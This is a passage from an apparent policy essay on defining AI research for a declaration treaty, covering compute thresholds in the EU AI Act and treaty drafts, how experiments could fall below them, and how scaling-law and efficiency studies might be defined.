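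The Geneva drafts of 1999 would have treated the experiment differently, assuming the bacterium was on the list. Under the definition that covered genetic modification "whatever the outcome", the laboratory would have known on the first day that it had to declare the work. Under another clause, which covered modifications that changed an agent's properties, it might not have known until it tested the bacterium in mice. A clause for other agents covered modification "to enhance pathogenicity", and would not have applied because the team wanted a weaker bacterium. The first definition, based on method, is the easiest to apply, but it would also have covered a great deal of harmless genetics.

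Scientists' reactions to the 2026 policy are more about this uncertainty than about any particular way of resolving it. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious-disease research generally. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were broad, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

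The pause that followed the 2025 order lends their worry some support. Of the 40 projects that Huxiu counts as suspended, about half concerned tuberculosis, and some antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen also had to stop. The policy left each funding agency to set out the details in guidance due in mid-November 2026, and kept suspended projects on hold until the agencies had both the guidance and a working review system.

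### What changes when the subject is AI

A treaty that listed "optimizers" or "reinforcement learning" as topics would have the same weakness as one that listed "pathogenicity and virulence". The topics are relevant, but most people who work on them do routine research. Tóth addressed this by adding size limits, and drafters of an AI treaty would probably use compute where he used floor area. Mahley's objection would then apply again, because many of the innovations behind large AI models came from small projects.

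Defining AI research by its results would avoid a list of methods, but somebody would have to forecast the results. The Stanford team that compared optimizers could not have known beforehand how much Muon's advantage would shrink as its models grew. If a treaty covered research expected to make training at least 1.2 times as efficient, the team would have had to guess whether to declare the study and decide which model size to base that guess on. If the duty to declare began only once a result appeared, the laboratory would declare the research after learning what it wanted to know.

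Drafters of an AI treaty would also lack the boundary between computational and physical work that American officials can use in biology. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational biology, except where it involves foreign institutions or people on a list of concern. Otherwise, a scientist may design a dangerous organism on a computer, and the ban becomes relevant when someone proposes to create it, which at least gives reviewers a physical step to look for. In AI research, the experiment and its product are both computation, so a treaty could not rely on such a step.

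### How much institutional review can settle

Supporters of a result-based definition can reply that scientists do not have to interpret it alone. Under the U.S. Government policy, each university that proposes work that could produce dangerous results must set up a review group of at least five people with relevant expertise. The group and the lead scientist weigh the risks and benefits, and if the project is a candidate for funding, they write a plan that changes the experiment where necessary. In the tuberculosis case, they might agree to test the altered bacterium in a few animals first and to stop at the first sign of more severe disease. The team would then know what to do next, even if nobody could say exactly how large the risk was.

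This general approach has worked for a long time. American researchers have followed NIH guidelines on genetic engineering for nearly 50 years, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to give the existing biosafety committees a stronger role while removing paperwork for low-risk research. As committees decide more cases, they can compare new proposals with earlier ones, and fewer experiments remain borderline. The new gain-of-function policy has no such body of decisions yet, which may partly explain the present alarm.

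A committee that decided only whether research should be declared could include doubtful cases without banning them. But committees in different countries could apply the definition very differently, and a committee inside an AI company would have reasons to decide that little of the company's work needed declaring. The American policy deals with the same risk by sending difficult cases to a single national board, which each year may also audit up to 25% of the decisions that research falls outside the policy. A treaty would need an international equivalent, with access to records of projects that laboratories had decided not to declare. Governments and companies would probably resist giving that access more than they would resist making declarations, because the records would describe research they had judged to be outside the treaty.

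## Large-scale pretraining runs and experiments

Pretraining compute is the nearest equivalent in AI research to enriched uranium, which nuclear negotiators could measure. Training a very large model requires running thousands of chips for weeks, and the number of operations they perform does not depend on the model's purpose. Legislators and treaty drafters have already written several definitions based on this number, with thresholds ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The definitions differ in which operations they count.

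### Estimating the compute in a training run

For a standard language model, the usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations the computer performs on each parameter for each token. To make a prediction, it multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

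The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain part of the EU's AI Act, recommend this formula and offer a second method based on hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Training the 70-billion-parameter model would take about a month on 5,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has and how long they were busy can use this method to check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

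The European Commission recommends the short formula only for certain dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Other models use only some of them, so a model with 700 billion parameters might use 40 billion for each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a ministry that counted all 700 billion parameters would get a figure more than seventeen times too high.

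The Commission accepts any compute estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%, so an honest report of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could describe a run that used slightly more than 10<sup>25</sup>. A declaration treaty could easily handle this by requiring a report whenever the top of the estimated range crosses the threshold. This uncertainty would be a bigger problem for a ban, since someone might be imprisoned for an apparent violation that was within the margin of error.

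### Thresholds already written down

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires reporting of training runs from 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and bans them from 10<sup>24</sup>. It sets a lower limit, 10<sup>23</sup>, for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Developers have released many of those models openly, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could stop anyone from changing them substantially. Miotti's earlier draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also has an upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but starts regulating at 10<sup>21</sup>.

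The AI Act comes closest of any law in force to a duty to declare. Under its text as of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or reasonably foreseeing that it will, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A second threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission had proposed 10<sup>22</sup> but raised it after a public consultation, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

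*California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It covers a developer as soon as the developer begins training a model with the intention of using that much compute. The developer must publish information about the model before or when releasing it, but does not have to register the training run.

The United States also briefly had a federal reporting requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover training runs planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized its proposal.

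The current texts and the main treaty draft count different things:

| Text | Fine-tuning | Synthetic training data | Exploratory and failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Counts as a training run | Not mentioned in the definition | Each run counts separately, but a large search for good settings counts as training |
| EU, 10<sup>23</sup> threshold | Counts | Does not count | Do not count |
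| EU, 10<sup>25</sup> threshold | Counts | Counts if the data are private | Do not count if only people learn from them |
| California | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data are examples that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. The Commission excludes publicly available synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

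The most important difference for a research treaty is in the last column. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. This is sensible in a law about products, because failed experiments during development don't make a model more dangerous. A research treaty, however, would exist largely to find out about such experiments.

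Drafters also have to define an operation. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so a laboratory that trained in an 8-bit format could argue that almost none of its operations counted. The Commission closes this loophole by counting every operation equally, whatever its format.

Defining runs by their cost would be worse, because whether a run was covered could depend on the rental price of chips. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, an earlier bill that never became law, would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million at the average price of cloud computing. A run of that size takes about 56 million chip-hours on H100s at half their peak speed. It would cost $112 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is above the bill's threshold, but $84 million at $1.50, which is below it.

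### What a number settles and what it misses

With a compute threshold, a ministry doesn't have to decide whether a project is basic research, as it does under the Additional Protocol, or guess what an experiment might produce, as American biologists must. Developers must choose a model's size and reserve chips before training starts, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. California's law directs officials to consider such advance knowledge when they review its definitions each year, along with how simple a definition is to apply and whether outsiders can verify it. For large runs, training compute does well on all three criteria.

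But a compute threshold detects large models, whether or not the research behind them is new. A company may learn very little from repeating a familiar recipe with 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a great deal from testing a new design with 10<sup>21</sup>. Some new research reaches the threshold later, because laboratories retest promising ideas at larger sizes before relying on them. A test using one-hundredth of the compute of the 70-billion-parameter run would take 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, enough to require a report under the treaty draft, but by then the laboratory would already know that the idea worked on small models.

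Training compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do. The Commission gives the example of a model with only 600 million parameters that used 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another of its examples has over six times as many parameters but used 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so only the smaller model crosses the EU's lower threshold.

Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold by July 2025, and possibly another 126, as The Stack reported when the guidelines came out. The EU exempts models that do only one kind of task, such as transcribing speech or forecasting the weather, so somebody has to judge how general a model is. This is easier than judging motives, since testers can try the model on other tasks, but they can only do so once it exists.

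### How much compute goes to experiments

The estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024 rests on several assumptions. Epoch AI began with press reports that the company had spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, and that its accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which brought research compute to $2 billion for 2024 and the total to $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of each final run, for a total of about $500 million. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

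These figures could be far off. OpenAI's totals come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and nobody outside the company knows how it separates research from training. Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' total spending from stock-market filings, which are firmer evidence, but they had to estimate the cost of the final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% depends heavily on one video model, whose training might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that family of models the share is about 12%, although this is too low because the research behind them remains in the total. Even with these uncertainties, final runs account for well under half of the spending at all three companies.

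Later evidence suggests that final runs can shrink while research grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5, released in 2025, than for that of GPT-4.5. Yet it projected that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Inspectors who monitored only the largest final runs would have seen a decline while research spending rose. OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate.

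### A hundred experiments below the threshold

Suppose a laboratory trains a hundred models to compare ways of preparing training data, and uses 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for each. That is enough to train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 280 billion tokens. Together the experiments use 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, fifty times the reporting threshold that Scher and colleagues propose, but no single run reaches it.

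The draft's clause on large searches for good settings might cover the work if the laboratory were varying something like the size of each training step. It fits less well when the models differ in their data. The draft also gives no minimum number of runs for a "large-scale" search.

One remedy is to add up the compute of all the runs in a project. Two of these runs come to exactly 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and a third takes the total over, so to evade the rule the laboratory would have to claim that its hundred runs belonged to at least fifty separate projects. Nobody would believe this if one team used the same code for all of them and put the results in one chart. A better rule than one based on the word "project" would be to add together all runs whose results the developer compares with one another. Researchers have to make such comparisons because a single run rarely shows which of two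 methods is better. But the evidence for them is in the laboratory's own records, which a dishonest laboratory could keep apart.

Adding up all the compute an organisation uses avoids arguments about where one project ends. The laboratory would cross 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP with its third experiment. But a university where fifty unconnected groups used 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP each would also cross it, although none of them had done anything large. The threshold for an organisation therefore has to be much higher than the threshold for a single run.

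Companies could try to stay under a compute threshold by moving experiments to subsidiaries. A treaty could address this by adding affiliates' compute to a developer's own, as California's law does with revenue when determining which developers are large. Companies could also move experiments to contractors. To cover these, drafters could borrow from the Additional Protocol, which makes a state responsible for research it funds or commissions, and require companies to report experiments they pay others to run.

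An organisation's total also needs a time limit, or every active laboratory would eventually cross the threshold. If the limit were a calendar year, a laboratory could stay under the threshold by running half its experiments in December and half in January. Counting over any twelve consecutive months prevents this.

For the largest companies an annual total has the opposite defect: it covers so much work that an inspector would learn almost nothing from it. At $2 for an hour on an H100, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI did not spend on final runs in 2024 would have bought 2.25 billion hours. If the chips had spent all that time training, at only 15% of their peak speed, they would have performed about 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That is enough for about 240,000 experiments of the size in the example, although the conversion is crude because some of the money went on other kinds of work. An inspector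 who knew only that OpenAI had passed its annual threshold could not tell which experiments to ask about. The annual total is more useful for deciding which organisations must declare. Each of them would then list its larger sets of experiments.

### What sixteen chips can do

A team could run the same hundred experiments without a large data centre. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and they calculate what such a site could achieve. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and chips that run at half their peak speed:

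16 × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second

At this rate the site needs 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Both runs would take twice as long with 16-bit arithmetic at the same share of peak speed.

The chip limit therefore supports the ban much better than it supports the duty to report. Few developers would wait two years for a model that others could train in days, and the 70-billion-parameter run would take nearly 13 years. But an unmonitored site can cross the reporting threshold in about a week, and inspectors would depend on its owner to tell them. They would also have trouble finding the site. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily locate data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen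 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, a very small expense for a company, though a large one for a hobbyist.

Experiments suit small sites well. Each run in the example would take about three and a half days, so one site could finish all hundred in a year, and ten sites could finish them in a little over five weeks. The ten sites could work separately and email their results to headquarters, whereas the chips in a large pretraining run must constantly exchange results over fast connections.

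The treaty draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or are networked to work together. Its rule against breaking up a cluster would not clearly apply to a company that bought ten separate small sets of chips from the start. Drafters could close this gap by counting all the chips that one organisation owns or rents, wherever they are. Ten independent start-ups would still fall outside the rule, but the treaty would have no obvious reason to add their work together.

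### When methods improve

A treaty with a fixed compute threshold would gradually stop covering the models its drafters had in mind, because researchers keep finding methods that need less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take about 10<sup>23</sup> in two years.

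The usual reply is that governments can revise the threshold. Miotti proposes that they meet at least once a year to do so. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China, the first members of the governing council, approved it.

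Europe's experience suggests that a power to revise thresholds is not enough. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. In July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief governments on an update (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026 it had still not committed to one, although experts and EU governments had asked for it and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the July 2026 text of the Act.

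France and Germany were pushing for a higher compute threshold to spare local companies, whereas thresholds are expected to fall under both treaty drafts. Each position makes sense for its purpose. The EU wants to single out the most advanced models, and a fixed threshold catches more of the models behind them as all developers use more compute. The treaty drafts are meant to keep every model below a certain level of capability, which developers can reach with less compute each year.

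Negotiators would have to decide what they wanted to learn from declarations before they could agree on any revision to the reporting threshold. They would raise it over time to follow what the leading laboratories were doing, or lower it to follow who could build a model of a given capability, which would require more and more small sites to report. Either change would be easier in a declaration treaty than in a ban, since newly covered laboratories could carry on working.

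### The tightest definition

A definition that combined the best parts of these texts might read:

> 1. A state shall declare every model that a developer has trained, or plans to train, with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This total includes all training of the model, all training of any earlier model from which it took parameters, and the generation of unpublished training data.
> 2. A state shall declare every organisation whose training runs together use more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in any twelve consecutive months, including runs by its affiliates and paid contractors. The organisation shall list each set of runs that together used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and whose results it compared with one another.
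> 3. All arithmetic operations count equally, whatever their number format.

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in mid-2025, few enough for an agency to examine one by one. The annual total in the second clause corresponds to about 320 H100s running all year at the rate calculated above. Most academic groups use far fewer, and OpenAI passed that level long ago.

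Both clauses depend on what researchers did, not on why they did it. The second requires inspectors to find out which runs a laboratory compared. The definition has no exemption for specialised models, because an exemption would require officials to judge how general each model was. A weather agency that trained a very large forecasting model would have to declare it, which seems a small burden in exchange for a simpler rule.

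Inspectors could check the first clause by counting the chips in a data centre, finding out how long a run lasted and comparing the resulting estimate of computation with the developer's figure. For the second clause, they could calculate the most computation that an organisation's known chips could have done in a year. They would need access to the laboratory's records to check the list, because they could not tell from the chips how it had divided that total among experiments.

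The definition would cover little ordinary machine learning. The largest runs in the Stanford comparison of optimizers used about 1/700 of the first threshold. Stanford would have to list the study only if the whole university passed the annual total and the study used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A frontier laboratory would have to list the hundred experiments in the example, but a start-up that ran them on 16 chips would not have to report anything.

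A large pretraining run is hard to split because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. If a developer stopped halfway and called the second half a new model, the first clause would add the halves together. It would also add together models that were trained separately and then had their parameters averaged, a case the Commission's rules also cover. Experiments are much easier to move outside the treaty's scope. A laboratory could wait for independent start-ups to try new methods, then buy the one that succeeded or read its paper. Since no compute threshold can cover such small-scale work without also covering most academic research, drafters would have to define some research by its subject.

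## Scaling-law studies

Scaling-law studies are probably the easiest frontier research to define by subject, because most follow the same steps. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a formula (the scaling law) to the results and use it to predict how a much larger model would perform. Developers need these predictions because they can usually afford to train a very large model only once.

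### How researchers fit a scaling law

The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The simplest scaling law is:

loss = E + a × C<sup>−b</sup>

C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The other term is the loss that more compute can remove, where *a* sets its size and *b* sets how quickly it shrinks. Researchers measure the loss of each small model and find the values of E, *a* and *b* that best match the measurements. They then enter the compute of a run too expensive to test to predict its loss.

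Suppose a laboratory trains five models, each with about 3.2 times as much compute as the one before, and gets these invented results:

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 3.70 |
| 3.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 3.38 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 3.11 |
| 3.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2.89 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.70 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> (predicted) | 1.95 |

The best fit is E = 1.7, *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss above 1.7. The five runs use about 1.46 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in total, less than 2% of the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP reporting threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H100s could finish them in about two and a half hours.

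Suppose the laboratory then repeats the five runs with a new training recipe. E and the loss at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP are the same, but *b* is 0.17. At 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP the new recipe has a higher loss, 3.89, so a single small test would have made the old one look better. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, however, the formula predicts that the old recipe would need 3.4 times as much compute to match the new one. The laboratory has used less than 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to find a recipe that should save more than 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

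OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, the same ratio as in the example.

### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the division of compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that the loss of language models falls smoothly along such curves. They also asked how a developer should divide its compute between model size and data. With 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, for example, a developer can train a model with 500 million parameters on 33 billion tokens, or one with 2 billion parameters on 8 billion tokens. They concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as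 much data.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training over 400 models. In one of their methods, they fixed a compute budget and trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more data so that every run used the whole budget. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest saw too little text. They repeated this at nine budgets, from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, and fitted a line through the best sizes. They found that parameters and data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for every tenfold increase in compute.

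Their formula has a separate term for each:

loss = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss caused by the model's limited size, and the third is that caused by limited training. If a developer always chooses the best N and D for its budget, the formula reduces to the simpler one, with *b* equal to αβ / (α + β). With Hoffmann's estimates of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, *b* is about 0.15.

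The team tested the result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion but was trained on over four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The two models had almost the same design, so most of the gain came from dividing the compute better between model size and training text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this change had the same effect as using between 1.75 and 4 times as much compute, depending on the size of the model.

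### What the curves predict now

Researchers have since fitted curves to more than loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) covers benchmark scores and the benefit of using more compute when a model answers. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) predicts how much of a scarce kind of data, such as text in one language, a developer should mix with general text. Other studies fit curves to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Scientists outside AI also use the method, as in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026).

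In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) used Hoffmann's formula for particle-physics models that classify the sprays of particles produced in collisions. They fitted it to runs of up to 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute. Every prediction was within 1% of the measured loss.

Meta ran a much larger study to plan Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's test runs used between 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. From these it calculated that the best model it could train with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. It decided to build one with 405 billion parameters. Meta also used small models to choose the mix of training data.

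*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that Meta's study took 6.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and Hoffmann's took 1.05 × 10<sup>23</sup>. These estimates count only published experiments, so the real totals were probably higher. Both are hundreds of times larger than the five-run example, yet Meta's study used less than 0.2% of the compute of the run it planned. Meta's study would also fall below the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP threshold at which a company must list a set of runs under the proposed definition of large-scale experiments.

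Real studies are larger partly because small models need careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no scaling law when they tried four combinations of training settings at each size. The law became visible with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. If the laboratory in the example needed 256 attempts at every size, its study would use 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. It would probably need fewer at the larger sizes, since Lourie and colleagues found that tuning becomes easier as models grow.

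Their smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so 16 chips could make 256 attempts in less than a day. But they warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate, and that some abilities do not improve predictably with scale. A frontier developer is therefore unlikely to rely on tiny models alone. Future studies may need less compute, since *Skaling* (2026) reports a formula that matches the accuracy of Hoffmann's with as little as a tenth of the compute.

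### Defining a study by its form or purpose

A treaty could define a scaling study by its form, as a planned series of models that differ in size, data or compute, with a curve fitted to the results. An engineer could recognise such a study without asking about motives, and the definition would cover Meta's study. But it would also cover *Data-optimal scaling of paired antibody language models* (2025), for which Shafiei Neyestanak, Burbach and colleagues trained 15 models of antibody sequences, in five sizes on three quantities of data. They wanted to know how many sequences a larger antibody model would need, and estimated 5.5 million.

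The definition would also cover theoretical work on models that process no real data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tried to explain why scaling laws exist. They argue that language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and that the resulting interference falls in inverse proportion to the model's width. To test this, they trained toy models of many widths to reconstruct lists of random numbers. A ministry would have to register these toy models alongside Meta's study unless it added a minimum size or a list of exempt fields to the definition.

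A definition by form would also miss some relevant work. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits curves to Pythia, a published set of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, so its analysis did not require a new series of models. A company could do the same with models it had already trained for other reasons. Meta did this in part when it used the older Llama 2 models to predict benchmark scores. If the drafters instead covered every fitted curve, even a student analyzing published results on a laptop would have to declare the work.

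A definition based on purpose, covering only research done to plan a run above a compute threshold, would exempt both the antibody and the toy models. It would cover Meta's study, because the paper states that the company wanted to find the best size for its flagship model. A company that wanted to avoid declaring such a study could describe it as research on methods. Lourie's study would be hard to classify even if everyone were honest. Some of its authors work at Meta, and they used their method to decide where to put a common component of language models. The paper doesn't mention a particular large run, but the answer would be useful to anyone planning one.

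A nuclear team's equipment often reveals its purpose, but a planning study needs no special equipment, and its small models can be identical to those in a university paper. Evidence of the study's purpose would be mostly in emails and meeting notes.

### The study as an annex to a large run

The remaining option is to define a study by its link to a declared run. A developer declaring a large run would attach every study it had used to choose the run's size, data or settings. The antibody and toy-model studies would need no declaration unless a frontier developer used them. Meta would have to attach its planning study, whatever the study was called, because it used that study to choose 405 billion parameters.

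This definition is based on use, which leaves more evidence than purpose does. Inspectors already know that the large run exists, and they can ask how the developer chose its settings. If the developer of a run like Llama 3 attached no annex, inspectors would have good reason to doubt the declaration, because few companies would commit 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without testing their choices first. The requirement would add little paperwork, since only developers of very large models would have to write an annex.

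The wording would need to limit what developers must declare about other people's research. Barnett lists Hoffmann's study among the innovations behind Llama 3, so a literal reading would require Meta to attach another company's experiments. A citation should be enough for published work, and developers should have to provide full descriptions only of studies that they, their affiliates or their contractors carried out.

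Before GPT-4's training finished, OpenAI voluntarily registered predictions of the model's scores on a programming test, and it hoped that registering predictions before large runs would become a common goal in the field. A treaty could require such predictions. If the finished model performed much better than predicted, inspectors could ask whether the developer had used undeclared data or methods. But the prediction might simply have been wrong, as some of OpenAI's were. For example, GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

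An annex that gave only the final formula would be hard to check. Meta's paper gives the best number of training tokens for a compute budget C as 0.29 × C<sup>0.53</sup>. For Meta's budget, this comes to about 10.5 trillion tokens rather than the 16.55 trillion the paper reports, presumably because the published values are rounded. *(Mis)Fitting*, a 2025 survey of scaling laws, found that every fitting decision it examined affected the result, and it therefore recommends much fuller reporting of these decisions. Inspectors would need the size, data and loss of each run to repeat the calculation.

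Companies would be reluctant to hand over scaling data because it would show competitors how well their methods scale. OpenAI did not even publish GPT-4's size or training compute. A reasonable compromise would be a short annex to the declaration, with the detailed results kept at the laboratory, where inspectors could consult them if they had questions.

### Runs that never happen or stay hidden

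The annex would miss any study that is not followed by a declared training run. A laboratory might complete a study, decide that the large model would be too expensive, and keep the results for later. Or it might train the model secretly, in which case inspectors would see neither the run nor the study. Unlike nuclear research declarations, an annex would give little early warning, because the developer would file it only when ready to declare the large run.

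A broader definition would be of limited help with secret runs, because a government willing to hide thousands of chips would be unlikely to declare a study that needs sixteen. But if an intelligence service found the study, the government could not excuse its failure to declare it under a definition by form, as it could under the annex rule, by replying that it had no large run to declare.

Abandoned runs are easier to deal with, at least at large companies. The treaty could require organisations that already have to declare their annual compute to report planning studies as well, even if no run follows. A definition along these lines might read:

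> (1) A developer that declares a training run shall describe every study that compared models trained with different amounts of compute and that it used to choose the run's size, data or settings, including studies by affiliates and paid contractors. For published studies by others, a citation is sufficient. (2) The description shall give the number of models, the compute used for the smallest and largest, what the developer varied and the performance it predicted for the declared run. The developer shall keep the results for each model available to inspectors. (3) An organisation that must declare its annual compute shall also describe any such study from which it calculated the best settings or expected performance of a run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, whether or not it starts that run.

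Hoffmann's study shows why the third clause is needed. Training Chinchilla took about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so under a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> its developer would not have had to declare the run or attach the study. Yet the paper includes calculations for models that would need up to 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The third clause would cover the study if the developer's annual compute was high enough, but a university that published the same calculations would normally be exempt.

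A company could try to avoid the third clause by fitting a curve without writing down a prediction for a large run, but this would be awkward because its managers would want to see the prediction before paying for the chips. As with other small experiments, a large company could also buy the results from a start-up below the annual threshold, and nobody would have to report the study until the buyer used it in a declared run.

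## Research on algorithmic efficiency

Research on algorithmic efficiency tries to get better results from the same compute, and it accounts for many of the experiments behind a large model. It includes new model designs, new training rules and faster ways of carrying out the same calculations. These projects share only a kind of result, unlike scaling studies, which all fit a curve to a series of models. A definition therefore has to begin with how researchers measure that result.

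### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an old method reaches a certain loss with C operations, and a new method reaches the same loss with fewer. The compute-equivalent gain, f(C), is the factor by which the compute falls:

new method's compute = C / f(C)

If the old method needs 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and the new one needs 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, the gain is 4.

The gain can change with C. In the invented example of two training recipes, used above to explain scaling laws, the new recipe did worse on small models and better on large ones. Their curves give these gains:

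| Old recipe's compute (FLOP) | New recipe's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 0.58 |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.0 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 5.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.7 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.0 |

The earlier example gave a factor of 3.4 at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP because it started from the new recipe's compute, whereas the table starts from the old recipe's. So even with perfect curves, a treaty that mentioned an efficiency gain would have to specify the scale and which recipe's compute was the starting point.

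### What 36 innovations cost to develop

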